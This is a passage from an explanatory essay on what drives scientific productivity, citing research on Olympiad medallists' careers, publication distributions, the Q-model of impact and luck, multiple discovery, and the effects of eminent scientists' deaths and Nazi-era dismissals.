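Each additional point scored on the two hardest problems was associated with a 1.3 percentage point increase in the chance of earning a doctorate, compared with 0.9 for each point on the other four.

Agarwal and Gaule also compared contestants with mathematicians in general. The 145 Olympiad gold medallists who earned a mathematics doctorate were 50 times as likely to win the Fields Medal, the subject's best-known prize, as doctoral graduates of the ten leading departments. The difference in ordinary publications was much smaller. Because the group is small, the ratio of 50 depends on a handful of winners, and the medal's age limit of 40 favours people who excel early. The gold medallists also did not necessarily make 50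 times as many discoveries, because even a modest rise in a group's average can multiply the number of its members above a very high bar.

### Does the medal itself cause success?

An Olympiad medal might help a career by impressing universities or giving a teenager confidence. Agarwal and Gaule tested this at the cut-offs between medals. In 2000, for example, 30 points earned gold and 29 earned silver, so contestants with almost the same score got different medals. If medals advanced careers, those just above a cut-off should have done noticeably better than those just below it.

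Contestants who scored just above the line for a better medal did not clearly do better later than those just below it. A better medal raised the chance of a doctorate by an estimated 1.4 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 5 points either way, and raised citations by about 1 per cent, with a margin of roughly 20 per cent. Medals probably have no large effect, but a moderate one remains possible. The comparison also doesn't measure the effects of months of preparation, because contestants on both sides of the line had been through it.

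### Equal scores and unequal careers

Among contestants with the same score, those from low-income countries were 15 percentage points less likely to earn a doctorate in mathematics than those from high-income countries. Agarwal and Gaule report that contestants from low-income countries also produced 34 per cent fewer publications and received 56 per cent fewer citations. The last two figures are differences in logarithms read directly as percentages, and an exact conversion gives 29 and 43 per cent. By the same arithmetic as before, the gap in citations is as large as the gap associated with a difference of 12 Olympiad points.

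Several explanations are possible. Poor countries have weaker universities, and talented people there may need a career that pays sooner. Contestants from poor countries may also train harder for the Olympiad, in which case the same score would reflect less underlying ability. Agarwal and Gaule could not separate these, but they found that medallists from low-income countries were no more likely than others to work in other academic fields. They also found no clear sign that these medallists had moved into visible jobs in industry.

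Agarwal and Gaule estimate that the whole group of Olympiad contestants would have had 10 per cent more publications and 17 per cent more citations if those from low- and middle-income countries had produced as much as those from rich ones. The calculation leaves out people who never reached an Olympiad. *The Economics of Talent* (2025), in the International Monetary Fund's magazine *F&D*, points out that about nine in ten of the world's young people live in developing economies, but most winners of the science Nobels were born in Europe, Japan or the United States.

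### Prizes beyond mathematics

The same economists extended the work to the Olympiads in physics, chemistry, informatics and biology. *Finding Young Einsteins* (Agarwal, Gaule and Jiang, 2025) reports that Olympiad medallists, who number about 1,000 a year, win 10 per cent of the most prestigious science prizes, and win them at 20 times the rate of graduates of top universities. Three in 100 gold medallists from the Mathematical Olympiad win a major prize. The 2024 draft (Agarwal, Gaule and Jiang, 2024) gave these figures as 5 per cent, 10 times and about 2 in 100, so the size of the advantage is uncertain.

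The draft also reports that bronze medallists from the Mathematical Olympiad were 9 times as likely to win a major prize as people who had been undergraduates at ten leading universities, silver medallists 24 times as likely and gold medallists 70 times. These figures rise steeply towards the top, where they would have levelled off if extra ability stopped mattering above a threshold.

Medals in chemistry and biology, by contrast, did not predict prizes. One possible reason is that laboratory sciences depend more on equipment and luck. Agarwal and colleagues doubt this, because former contestants in mathematics have also won 11 prizes in other sciences. They suggest that mathematical problems may better test the thinking that science needs, or that mathematics contests attract more entrants and so find stronger ones. Nobody has yet tested these explanations against each other.

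### Ability and invention

Studies of whole populations avoid the problem of restricted range. In Finland, Philippe Aghion and colleagues compared men's scores on an army entrance test with their later patents. According to a summary by Agarwal and colleagues, being in the top tenth for IQ added 2 to 3 percentage points to the chance of becoming an inventor, which averaged 1 per cent. People in the top tenth would then be roughly three times as likely as average to become inventors, and would make up about a third of all inventors.

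Agarwal and Gaule describe the Finnish correlation between spatial ability and invention as relatively weak. A correlation can be weak even when invention rates differ greatly by ability, because very few people become inventors, even in the top tenth by ability. If 3.25 per cent of the top tenth become inventors and the overall rate is 1 per cent, the correlation between being in the top tenth and being an inventor is only about 0.08.

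Alex Bell and colleagues found that children in the United States with higher mathematics scores in third grade, at about age eight, were more likely to hold patents as adults. Background also made a large difference. According to Agarwal and Gaule, children from the richest 1 per cent of families were ten times as likely to become inventors as children from families below the median income, and children born in Massachusetts were five times as likely as those born in Alabama. These groups may differ in average ability, but they also differ in their schools and their chance of growing up near inventors.

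### Ability, training and opportunity

Within the range these tests cover, more able people produce more research, and the evidence shows no level at which the gain stops. This is strong evidence against the threshold hypothesis. It is weaker evidence about what would happen if a given researcher became more able, because people with high scores also differ from others in many other ways.

Training also affects Olympiad scores. *Developing Math Talent Worldwide*, by Agarwal and Gaule, reports a trial with 620 gifted students from 44 countries. They randomly chose which students received a place on an 18-week course in combinatorics, one of the four branches of mathematics in the Olympiad. Among the students who later competed there, those who had received a place did better on the combinatorics problems. A high score therefore partly reflects good teaching, which may also help a mathematician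 later. Agarwal and Gaule use "talent" to mean a teenager's ability to solve problems, whether it comes from innate ability or from practice.

Lubinski and Benbow report that the American children who moved through school faster, for instance by skipping grades, went on to publish more research than equally able classmates. The same difficulty arises here, because faster schooling may have increased their later output, or the most motivated children may have been the ones who sought it.

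If training, family support and motivation raise both test scores and later research, the slope overstates the effect of ability alone. Luck on the day of the exam makes the measured slope too shallow. If luck accounted for a fifth of the variation in Olympiad scores, the measured slope would be four fifths of the true one. Nobody knows which bias is larger, and the results from poor countries suggest that the effect of ability also depends on whether a person can get into research.

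## Ability, number of attempts and luck in scientific careers

Researchers differ far more in how much they publish than in how they score on tests. IQ scores follow a bell curve only because test makers fit them to one, but many abilities measured in natural units also vary within narrow limits. Shockley (1957), in *On the Statistics of Individual Variations of Productivity in Research Laboratories*, found that some scientists published at least fifty times as fast as others, a much larger difference than in how fast people run a mile or talk. Zener (1968) used Shockley's data to show that in a typical large laboratory, more than a third of the staff published nothing in four years, and a very small fraction wrote a large part of the papers.

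Two rules of thumb describe this heavy tail. In 1926 the statistician Alfred Lotka counted the publications of several thousand chemists and physicists, and found that the number of authors with n papers falls roughly as 1/n². For every 100 authors with one paper, there are about 25 with two, 11 with three and one with ten. About 61 per cent of authors write only one paper. The historian of science Derek de Solla Price later proposed that half the papers in a field are written by a group whose size is the square root of the total number of authors. In a field of 100 authors, 10 would write half the papers, and in a field of 10,000, only 100 would.

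Price's law follows approximately from Lotka's law if Lotka's law holds even for the most prolific authors. In a field of 10,000 authors, however, the most prolific would then have about 6,000 papers. If nobody can write more than 300, half the papers come from about 450 authors, rather than the 100 predicted by Price's law. Price's law therefore exaggerates the concentration in large fields, but even 450 is less than 5 per cent of the authors.

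If the best scientists produce fifty times as much as their colleagues because they are only somewhat more able, then small differences in ability have very large effects on output. But the effects could be slight if luck and reputation produce that gap.

### Eight abilities multiplied together

Shockley, one of the boys Terman's team had turned down, thought that small differences in ability could fully explain why a few scientists publish far more than the rest. To publish a paper, a scientist has to think of a good problem, work on it, recognise a worthwhile result, decide when to stop and write it up, write adequately, learn from criticism, submit the paper to a journal, and persist with any changes the journal wants. Shockley proposed that a scientist's output is proportional to the product of their abilities at these eight tasks. Someone 50 per cent better than a colleague at each task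 would therefore produce 1.5⁸, or about 25, times as much. An improvement of only 9 per cent at each would double output.

When output is the product of many independent factors, its distribution tends to have a heavy tail. The logarithm of output is then the sum of the factors' logarithms, and a sum of many independent quantities tends to follow a bell curve. A quantity whose logarithm follows a bell curve has a log-normal distribution. According to *Leaky Pipelines*, people often fit a power law such as Lotka's to data without checking carefully whether a log-normal distribution fits better.

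The factor of 25 requires a scientist to be 50 per cent better than average at all eight abilities. If one scientist in six is that much better at any given ability, and the abilities are unrelated, only one in 1.7 million is that much better at all eight. A scientist who is 50 per cent better at four abilities and average at the rest produces five times the average output. Greater intelligence probably helps more with finding problems than with the determination to submit a paper. If it raised only three abilities by 50 per cent, output would be 3.4 times as high.

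There may also be a limit to how much greater ability can raise output. mathscinotes' *Product Design vs Research* (2016) scores each ability in the model from 0 to 1. If each score is the chance of getting past that step, a scientist with 0.5 at every step completes 0.4 per cent of projects, and one with 0.75 completes 10 per cent, again about 25 times as many. But a scientist with 0.9 at every step already completes 43 per cent, so a perfect score at every step would multiply output by only 2.3. Further gains would have to come from working faster or choosing better problems.

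Shockley's data were counts of papers, and two of his eight abilities concern dealing with journals, so the model explains publication better than discovery. *William Shockley on what makes a person who publishes a lot* traces the eugenics he later promoted partly to the paper that presented this model. But the model only multiplies the eight abilities together, and this does not depend on whether people inherit any of them.

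### When success brings success

Early success can also lead to later success, even between scientists of equal ability. A scientist whose first papers attract attention gets grants, students and a better post, which make the next papers easier to write and more likely to attract attention. The sociologist Robert Merton called this the Matthew effect, after the Gospel verse in which those who have will be given more. Economists and sociologists also call it cumulative advantage.

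The shape of the distribution can't show which explanation is right. If luck multiplies a scientist's resources by a random factor each year, then after twenty years those resources have been multiplied by twenty random factors. This gives a log-normal distribution, just as Shockley's eight abilities do. Kwiek and Szymula (2024) report from earlier work that most highly productive assistant and associate professors remained so as they rose through the ranks, but both explanations predict this.

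A better test is to compare people whose ability is nearly equal but whose luck differed. In *Chance, Persistent Advantage, and the Generative-AI Era in Open-Source Package Careers*, Ibrahim and Zaki (2026) cite such a comparison by Thijs Bol and colleagues, in which applicants who narrowly won a grant later received more than twice as much further funding as those who narrowly lost. Early luck therefore attracts money, but this comparison does not show how many more discoveries the money brought.

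Measures of ability taken before a career starts provide evidence in the other direction, because later scientific success cannot have affected them. Teenagers' Olympiad scores predict their citations decades later, and among contestants with almost the same score, winning a better medal made no clear difference to citations.

Ibrahim and Zaki tried to separate lasting differences from momentum by following programmers who publish code packages for others to build on. They measured each project's impact by how many other packages came to depend on it. If a programmer has a lasting advantage, even projects far apart in their career should have similar impact, whereas if success gives only a temporary boost, the similarity should fade as projects get further apart. Across about 14,000 careers, the lasting part accounted for about a fifth of the similarity and the fading part for the rest.

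That split is sensitive to how Ibrahim and Zaki filled a gap of more than two years in the records. They used interpolation, which produces smooth changes that can look like momentum. They had divided the programmers into two halves at the start, and without the interpolated figures, the lasting part rose to about a third of the similarity in one half and all of it in the other. Programmers do seem to differ in a lasting way, but it is unclear from these data how much this matters compared with momentum. The split may also be different for scientists.

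### Do more papers bring more successes?

Wang and Barabási (2021) point out in *The Science of Science* that Albert Einstein published 248 papers and Charles Darwin 119. Peter Higgs had published only 25 when he won the Nobel Prize at 84 for predicting the Higgs boson, and Gregor Mendel published only seven. Great scientists may therefore stand out by making many attempts or by having a high success rate.

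The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton emphasised the number of attempts. In *Select Publication Abstracts*, he reports that he divided the lives of ten classical composers into five-year periods and found that the number of major works in a period depended, apart from chance, on how many works the composer wrote in that period. His equal-odds rule extends this to science. If every paper has about the same chance of being a hit, a scientist who writes 10% more papers can expect 10% more hits, which means the elasticity of hits with respect to papers is 1.

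The theory behind the rule goes back to the psychologist Donald Campbell, who argued in 1960 that creative thought depends on blind variation and selective retention. People produce ideas without knowing which will work, test them and keep the ones that do. James Watson, for example, used models to try four arrangements for how the four bases of DNA pair up. Only one worked, and it was not his favourite, in which each base pairs with its own kind. His search was blind in the sense that he could not tell in advance which of these arrangements was right, but it was not random, because he knew enough chemistry to ignore most others.

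If scientists cannot foresee which ideas will succeed, experience will not raise their success rate much, and they will need more attempts to have more successes. A more able scientist might still be better at predicting which ideas will succeed, and so have a higher success rate throughout a career.

If the rule holds, scientists with many papers should get more citations in total but not more per paper. Data on 1.5 million inventors, 1,742 psychologists in German-speaking countries and 20,296 scientists from many fields fit this prediction. In all three groups, the correlation between the number of patents or papers and total citations was between 0.59 and 0.77, while the correlation with citations per patent or paper was never above 0.07.

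Even if the odds of success are equal on average, some people can have better odds than others. In *Strict Equal Odds*, Forthmann, Szardenings and colleagues (2020) calculated how much the number of hits would vary among people with the same output if everyone had the same success rate. Greater variation than this would show that success rates differ between people, while significantly less would be strong evidence against the equal-odds rule itself.

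In *Quantity and Quality in Scientific Productivity* (2022), Forthmann and Dumas examined 50 eminent American neurosurgeons. Surgeons with more papers tended to have more citations, with a correlation of 0.61. But a model that gave each surgeon a separate rate of citations per paper fitted the data far better than one that gave them all the same rate, and six surgeons had clearly higher rates than almost all the others. These differences may reflect ability, the hospitals where the surgeons worked, or luck. Because the sample contains only eminent surgeons, it may not represent neurosurgeons in general.

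These tests compare different people, so they don't show what would happen if one scientist doubled their output. Running twice as many equally good experiments would probably lead to more discoveries, but splitting each result into two papers would not.

### A personal factor and a random one

In *Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact* (2016), the physicist Roberta Sinatra and her colleagues built a model that separates how many papers a scientist publishes from how good each one tends to be. They first looked at when 2,887 physicists published their most cited paper, and found that it was equally likely to be any paper in the sequence, from the first to the last. If a physicist has 50 papers, each has a 2 per cent chance of being the most cited. Physicists often do their best-known work when young because they publish most then.

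Chance alone could explain this timing, but not how highly cited papers are distributed among scientists. Wang and Barabási (2021), in *The Q-Factor*, describe a chance-only model in which scientists differ in how many papers they write but not in ability. If this model were right, scientists would have highly cited papers in proportion to their output. In the data, some scientists have more than their output would predict.

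The Q-model therefore writes the impact of a paper as

S = Q · p

S is the number of citations a paper receives in its first ten years. Each scientist has a Q that stays the same for their whole career, while p is drawn at random for each paper from a distribution that everyone in the field shares. A scientist with twice the Q gets, on average, twice as many citations per paper.

Researchers estimate Q by averaging the logarithms of a scientist's citation counts, subtracting a constant for the field and converting back from logarithms. The estimate is therefore proportional to the geometric mean of the counts, so one lucky success has little effect. If one of a scientist's 20 papers had received ten times as many citations, the estimate would rise by only 12 per cent.

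In this model, a scientist with a fixed Q can have more successes only by writing more papers. A scientist with a higher Q would have more successes from the same number of papers. The table below compares doubling Q with doubling the number of papers for a scientist who has written 100, assuming that one SD of luck multiplies citations by 2.7. A paper counts as a hit if it is at least 3 SDs above the scientist's typical paper on the logarithmic scale.

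| Result | Twice as many papers | Twice the Q |
|---|---|---|
| Expected total citations | 2 times | 2 times |
| Expected number of hits | 2 times | About 8 times |
| Typical citations of the best paper | About 1.3 times | 2 times |

Nobody has measured how much Q rises with each SD of IQ, so we can't treat twice the Q as twice the intelligence. But as in the search models, a better average matters most for the rarest successes.

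### How much is luck?

Janosov, Battiston and Sinatra (2019), in *Success and luck in creative careers*, applied the model to 28 kinds of creative work, using data on 1.2 million scientists as well as film-makers, musicians and authors. In the model, the logarithm of impact is the sum of the logarithms of Q and p, so its variance, a measure of spread, splits into a personal part from Q and a random part from p. The random part was larger in every field. In science, it ranged from 52 per cent of the variance in theoretical computer science to 56 per cent in astronomy. It was 55 per cent for book authors and 51 per cent for classical musicians.

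The fields are so similar that the method may be detecting something common to all creative careers, or to all counts of popularity. It treats any variation between works by the same person as luck. If a chemist chooses a brilliant problem one year and a dull one the next, the method counts the difference as luck, even though a more able chemist might have chosen differently.

Luck also comes in runs. In *Hot Streaks in Artistic, Cultural, and Scientific Careers*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2017) studied 20,040 scientists and found that the two most cited papers of a career were 1.57 times as likely to be consecutive as they would be by chance. A constant Q cannot explain this, so their model lets a scientist's typical impact rise for a while, in a "hot streak", and then fall back to about its former level. By this measure, 90 per cent of scientists had at least one hot streak, and usually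 only one. It most often lasted about 3.7 years and could begin at any point in the career.

Scientists' papers had more impact during these streaks, but they did not publish more of them. The same person could therefore do much better work for a few years without any obvious gain in ability. A streak may come from one good idea that yields several papers, in which case the citation counts include the same discovery several times. Ibrahim and Zaki cite later work in which a period of exploration tended to precede a streak. If exploration helps to cause streaks, how scientists use their time may matter as well as their ability.

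### Does Q measure ability?

A high Q may partly reflect fame, although Sinatra and colleagues describe Q as individual ability. 80,000 Hours' *How much do people differ in productivity* (2021) notes that citations could be heavy-tailed even if scientific ability is not, for example if everyone cites the paper that already has the most citations.

Simkin (2021), in *Stochastic modeling of scientific impact*, took this possibility further by building a model in which talent does not exist. He started from evidence on how misprints spread through reference lists, suggesting that scientists copy about 80 per cent of citations from other papers. He simulated 1,000 scientists with 25 papers each. They made their first citations at random. After that, they copied citations from recent papers, were more likely to copy those to authors who already had many, and added some citations of their own work.

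In more than half of Simkin's simulations, at least one scientist had three or more of the 25 most cited papers. If citations had fallen on papers regardless of author, the chance of this would have been about 0.2 per cent. The simulated careers also resembled the real ones in the Q-model study, even though no simulated scientist was better than any other. Simkin adds that Sinatra and colleagues miscalculated one prediction of the chance-only model. Correcting the error narrows the gap between that model and the Q-model, though the Q-model still fits better.

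The simulation shows only that reputation could have produced these patterns. Simkin offers some outside evidence from a list of the 100,000 most cited scientists, which includes only 22 of 60 winners of the Fields Medal and 6 of 22 winners of the Abel Prize, another leading award in mathematics. Andrew Wiles, who proved Fermat's Last Theorem, is not on it. But Simkin also points out that the list includes less than 1 per cent of mathematicians and 27 per cent of Abel winners, which would be very unlikely if citations were completely random. Abel winners are thus about 29 times as likely as other mathematicians to be on the list. It also includes 90 of 97 recent Nobel winners.

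Other evidence links citations to recognised achievement. Del Giudice (2019), in *How well do bibliometric indicators correlate with scientific eminence*, combined the quantity and quality of scientists' publications in one index and found that it predicted eminence well, with a standardised coefficient of 0.70. But eminence also depends on reputation, so this can't fully answer Simkin.

Ibrahim and Zaki argue that researchers should not interpret a stable personal factor as ability. They point out that the Q-model's equations would be the same if Q reflected a scientist's education or university, as Sinatra and colleagues acknowledge. They also cite experiments with music, where social influence weakened the link between a song's quality and its success. Janosov and colleagues' film data illustrate the problem by giving Christopher Nolan a Q of 1,719 and Michael Curtiz, who directed *Casablanca*,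 a Q of 4.8. Both figures come from the number of ratings on a film website founded decades after Curtiz died, a measure that probably favours recent films.

Q is best understood as a mixture of ability, position and reputation. If reputation makes up much of Q, the Q-model overstates the effect of ability on discovery.

### Luck in citations and luck in the laboratory

The random factor p also combines two kinds of luck. Two equally important papers can receive very different numbers of citations because one appeared in a popular journal or had a memorable title. This kind of luck changes who gets the credit but not what scientists discover. Luck can also affect the discovery itself, when one of two equally good experiments happens to produce a more important result.

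In September 1928 Alexander Fleming returned from holiday to his London laboratory and found that mould had contaminated a dish of bacteria. Penicillin from the mould had killed the bacteria near it. Simonton, in *Creativity in Science*, calls this true serendipity because Fleming found something he had not been looking for. He uses "pseudo-serendipity" for cases in which scientists find what they wanted by an unexpected route.

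Ohid Yaqub, who studies innovation, distinguishes four types of serendipity. In the Walpolian type, researchers look for one thing and find another, as when Roy Plunkett was trying to make a refrigerant in 1938 and found Teflon. In the Mertonian type, they solve the problem they set out to solve, but in an unexpected way. Charles Goodyear spent years trying to make rubber withstand heat and cold, and reportedly succeeded after a mixture of rubber and sulphur touched a hot stove. In the Bushian type, researchers with no particular target find the answer to an existing problem. In the Stephanian type, they also have no particular target, but find something whose use becomes clear only later.

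More experiments create more opportunities for all four, and ability affects how many of those opportunities lead to a discovery. Fleming had already discovered lysozyme, an enzyme in tears that kills some bacteria, so he had good reason to look closely at a contaminated culture dish that someone else might have thrown away. Simonton argues that scientific genius includes the ability to exploit chance. Abler researchers cannot control which accidents happen, but they may recognise a larger share of the useful ones.

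Nobody has separated the luck term p into luck in citations and luck in research. If p is mostly luck in citations, much of the apparent chance is measurement error, and ability matters more for discovery than the split in Janosov and colleagues' data suggests. If p is mostly luck in research, single discoveries are hard to predict even with complete knowledge of the people involved.

### Large chance and steep returns

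Ability can greatly increase a researcher's average success even when chance largely determines whether a single paper succeeds. Suppose one researcher's papers each have a 1 per cent chance of being hits and an abler colleague's each have a 4 per cent chance. Almost all of both researchers' papers will fail. If they write the same number, who wrote a paper explains less than 1 per cent of the variation in whether it is a hit. Yet the abler researcher can expect four times as many hits and, if each writes 100 papers, has about an 88 per cent chance of having more hits than the other.

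The same happens with the Q-model's figures. If luck accounts for 54 per cent of the variation in single papers and affects each paper independently, it accounts for only about 10 per cent of the variation in the average of ten. Hot streaks and cumulative advantage make luck average out more slowly, because one lucky paper then affects the papers around it.

For science as a whole, luck averages out even further. If a thousand researchers write 100 papers each, and each paper has a 1 per cent chance of being a hit, they can expect 1,000 hits in total, and the actual number will usually be within about 60 of that. If the success rate rose to 4 per cent, they could expect 4,000 hits, though it would still be almost impossible to predict which papers would succeed. There would be fewer than 4,000 separate discoveries if some researchers found the same thing.

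## Would someone else have made the discovery?

A scientist's record can overstate how much that scientist added to science, because a rival might have found the same thing soon after. For example, INSEAD Knowledge recounts that Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray disclosed their telephones on the same day. Bell got the patent and the fame, but people would probably have had telephones at about the same time without him.

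Studies of gifted people and scientific careers compare individuals, and they find that abler people discover more. But if everyone in a field became abler, some of their extra discoveries would duplicate one another. The field's gain depends on how often researchers find what others would have found anyway, and on whether they help or hinder the people around them.

### Discoveries made more than once

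In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of about 150 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently. They argued that once a society has the knowledge needed for a discovery, someone will make it. In a typical case, Thomas Edison and Joseph Swan both patented incandescent lamps in 1879. The Psychologist explains how a sociologist can conclude from this that the lamp would have appeared even if either man had never been born.

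Merton went further and argued that all discoveries are in principle multiple. *Classics in Historiography of Science* quotes his view that discoveries made only once are the ones that need a special explanation. The chemist and physicist Henry Cavendish left many findings unpublished, and other scientists later made the same discoveries independently. Merton also thought that many discoveries have a single discoverer only because others working on them stopped when they heard the news. The idea of multiple discovery also had many discoverers, and Merton (1963) lists historians, engineers, lawyers, Marxists and anti-Marxists among them.

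Merton still thought ability mattered. He found that the physicist Lord Kelvin had taken part in at least 32 multiple discoveries, which he shared with 30 other scientists in total. Each would have happened without Kelvin, but it took many people, some of them also very eminent, to do what he did alone. A great scientist can therefore contribute as much as many ordinary ones and still make few discoveries that nobody else would have made.

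### What chance predicts

Simonton replied that the lists fit a process in which many people each have a small chance of success, and that they don't show discoveries to be inevitable. The Poisson distribution describes how often an event happens under those conditions. In 1963 Price had compared it with 264 multiple discoveries that Merton had studied. The two match fairly closely if we assume that there were 1,000 possible discoveries, each made once on average.

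| Independent discoverers | Merton's cases | Poisson prediction for 1,000 possible discoveries |
|---|---|---|
| None | Unknown | 368 |
| One | Not counted | 368 |
| Two | 179 | 184 |
| Three | 51 | 61 |
| Four or more | 34 | 19 |

If discoveries were inevitable, most of them would have many discoverers. If possible discoveries had an average of five discoverers each, fewer than 1 per cent would go unfound, and more would have five discoverers than two. In Merton's cases, discoveries with two discoverers are by far the most common. If the average were one, 37 per cent of possible discoveries would go unfound and another 37 per cent would have only one discoverer.

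This reply has weaknesses too. The lists leave out the two largest groups in the table, so Simonton had to infer them. If scientists drop a problem when they hear that someone has solved it, as Merton thought, the number of discoverers stays low even when someone else would certainly have made the discovery. Merton's cases also include nearly twice as many discoveries with four or more discoverers as the Poisson distribution predicts, which suggests that some problems were much easier to solve at the time than others.

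### How duplication grows with the number of able researchers

Suppose a field has 1,000 problems that its researchers could solve with present methods. Each researcher solves five a year, choosing them at random without knowing what the others are doing. The Poisson distribution then gives the number of different problems the field solves in a year.

| Researchers | Solutions, including duplicates | Different problems solved | Share of these that two or more people solved | Problems added by one more researcher |
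|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 500 | 393 | 23% | 3.0 |
| 200 | 1,000 | 632 | 42% | 1.8 |
| 400 | 2,000 | 865 | 69% | 0.7 |

Doubling the number of researchers from 100 to 200 raises the number of problems solved by 61 per cent, and doubling it again to 400 adds 37 per cent, because more researchers solve the same problems as each other. A λ below 1 represents this duplication.

The same happens if there are still 100 researchers but each becomes able to solve ten problems a year. Together they produce 1,000 solutions to 632 different problems, so output per person doubles but the field's progress rises by 61 per cent. If only one of the 100 had improved, that person would have solved about six problems that nobody else solved, instead of three. A researcher who alone becomes more able can therefore add proportionally more discoveries, even though the field's total rises much less than proportionally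 when everyone improves.

This result assumes that greater ability doesn't bring new problems within reach. If researchers who each solve ten problems a year can also choose from 2,000 problems instead of 1,000, together they solve 787 different ones, exactly twice as many as before.

Duplication is rare in at least one modern field. Biologists who work out a protein's structure almost always submit it to a public database, usually before they publish. The economists Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein used these submissions to see when separate teams were working on closely related proteins. Clancy reports in *How common is independent discovery?* that 2.9 per cent of proteins involved more than one independent discovery, close to the rate Hagstrom reported for science in 1974. In the Poisson model, a rate of 2.9 per cent means about 94 per cent of an additional team's structures would be new.

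But this rate covers only teams that were working at the same time, and leaves out rivals who would have started later if nobody had solved the structure. Suppose a finding would have taken another four years on average without its discoverer. The discoverer has then contributed four years' use of the finding, and anything others build on it in that time. If twice as many able people were ready to take up the problem, the expected delay would be two years, and the discoverer would have contributed half as much.

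### A few leading scientists or many ordinary ones

The Spanish philosopher José Ortega y Gasset believed that science depends on large numbers of ordinary researchers. The Spectator (1972) quotes his claim that experimental science owes much of its progress to men "astoundingly mediocre, and even less than mediocre". If he was right, a field needs many researchers, and the ability of each one matters less.

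The sociologists Jonathan and Stephen Cole tested this claim by looking at whose work physicists cite. *The Ortega Hypothesis* (1972) reports that a relatively small number of physicists produced the work that later discoveries built on. Even papers of minor importance disproportionately cited eminent scientists. The Coles suggested that having fewer scientists might not slow scientific progress.

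Citations are doubtful evidence for this. Physicists rarely cite the person who built their equipment or the failed experiment that saved them a year. Simkin's evidence on misprints suggests that scientists also copy many references from other papers, which favours work that is already well known. *Secondary and Tertiary Citing* (Hoerman and Nowicke, 1995) found signs of such copying in the literature on the Ortega hypothesis.

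Even perfect citation records would not show whose work was replaceable. If ten physicists race to solve a problem, the winner gets the citations, although any of the other nine might have solved it a month later. If a thousand young physicists include ten future leaders whom nobody can yet identify, admitting only 500 of the thousand would lose five of those leaders on average. Physics could shrink without losing future leaders only if universities could identify them in advance.

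### When leading scientists die

The sudden death of a scientist gives better evidence, because it removes one person for reasons unrelated to the state of the field. *Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2010) studied 112 leading American life scientists who died unexpectedly, at an average age of 57. It compared their co-authors with similar co-authors of leading scientists who had not died. It counted each co-author's papers, giving more weight to those in more highly cited journals.

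The co-authors' output fell by 5 to 8 per cent and did not recover. Each star had 47 co-authors on average, so their combined loss equalled the normal output of two to four co-authors, although this estimate counts some joint papers more than once. The effect took three or four years to become clear, perhaps because the co-authors were still using the star's last ideas and grants.

Azoulay and colleagues then looked at which co-authors had lost most. Those whose research topics were closest to the star's lost 12 per cent. Those who worked at the same institution as the star lost no more than those elsewhere. The loss was no greater when the star had sat on grant panels or had unusually large grants, but it was greater when other scientists had cited the star heavily. This suggests that losing the star's ideas hurt the co-authors more than losing the star's influence over funding, though the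 economists could not rule out that the star's influence over journal editors had also helped them.

In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) studied 3,076 narrow subfields in which 452 leading life scientists had worked before dying while still active. They compared these with about 31,000 similar subfields whose leading scientists were still alive. After a death, the scientist's former collaborators published 20.7 per cent fewer papers in the subfield than expected from the comparison, and everyone else published 8.6 per cent more.

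Collaborators had written only about 11 per cent of each subfield's papers, so the fall in their output reduced the total by about 2 per cent, while other scientists increased it by nearly 8 per cent. The overall increase was 5.2 per cent, which is too small to distinguish reliably from no change.

Most of the extra papers came from scientists who had done little or no work in the subfield before. Their papers cited more recent research and were less likely to build on the star's work. Many were influential. Non-collaborators published about 38 per cent more papers that ranked among the most cited 1 per cent in medicine and biology, while the number of their papers in the bottom half showed no clear change.

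Leading scientists can apparently keep newcomers away without trying to. Of the 452 stars who died, only three had sat on federal grant panels in their last five years, and only three had edited journals. But papers by non-collaborators rose by about 13 per cent after the death of a star with more citations than the median, compared with 4 per cent after the death of one with fewer. Azoulay and colleagues conclude that outsiders were reluctant to challenge someone so eminent. Newcomers also seemed to enter less often when the star's collaborators sat on grant panels or received much of the subfield's funding.

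These deaths did not clearly make science as a whole more productive. The newcomers published no more papers in total than similar scientists elsewhere, so they had moved from other subjects and left work there undone. The comparison also begins late in most of the stars' careers, often when their work was slowing, so it doesn't measure what they contributed to their fields in earlier decades. That may have been far greater than the progress they later held back.

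### Dismissals in Nazi Germany

From April 1933 the Nazi government dismissed more than a thousand academics, about 15 per cent of the total, because they were Jewish or because it considered them politically unreliable. Some departments lost more than half their professors and others lost none. The economist Fabian Waldinger compared these departments to see what happened to the scientists who stayed.

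Waldinger (2011), in *Peer effects in science*, found no sign that physicists, chemists and mathematicians published less after losing colleagues from their own university, even outstanding ones. In another version of the study, he found that losing good co-authors did lower professors' output. He estimated that losing one co-author of average quality reduced it by about 13 per cent in physics and 16.5 per cent in chemistry. As with the life scientists, working on the same problems mattered more than being at the same university.

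Students were more vulnerable when professors left their department, because they did not yet know scientists elsewhere. According to Clarivate's summary, Waldinger found that doctoral students whose departments lost professors were less likely to publish their dissertations in leading journals and had worse job prospects.

The departments also produced less research overall. Waldinger (2016), in *Bombs, brains, and science*, estimates that losing 10 per cent of its scientists lowered a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations, and that the drop lasted. A department's output can fall even if the remaining professors are as productive as before, because it loses the work of those who left and may not find equally good replacements. But Germany's loss was larger than the world's, since many of the dismissed scientists continued their research in other countries.

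### Émigré chemists and Soviet mathematicians

Many of the dismissed chemists went to the United States. The economists Petra Moser, Alessandra Voena and Waldinger found that patents by American inventors rose by 31 per cent in the émigrés' research fields relative to the fields of other German chemists. The émigrés might have chosen fields that were already about to grow, so the economists repeated the analysis using the fields of all dismissed chemists, including those who went elsewhere, and again found a substantial increase.

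Most of this increase came from inventors new to the émigrés' fields. Inventors who already worked there did not become noticeably more productive. The 31 per cent therefore partly reflects inventors moving between fields, and American invention as a whole probably grew by less.

The arrival of Soviet mathematicians had a very different effect. Before the Soviet Union collapsed, its mathematicians worked largely apart from those in the West and became especially strong in certain branches of the subject. After 1992 many of them moved to American universities. The economists George Borjas and Kirk Doran compared American mathematicians who worked in those branches with those who worked in others.

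American mathematicians whose research overlapped with the newcomers' published less than before. They became more likely to move to a lower-ranked university or stop publishing, and less likely to write a highly cited paper. The newcomers' own papers made up for the decline, but Borjas and Doran found no evidence that the newcomers had greatly increased the total amount of mathematics produced.

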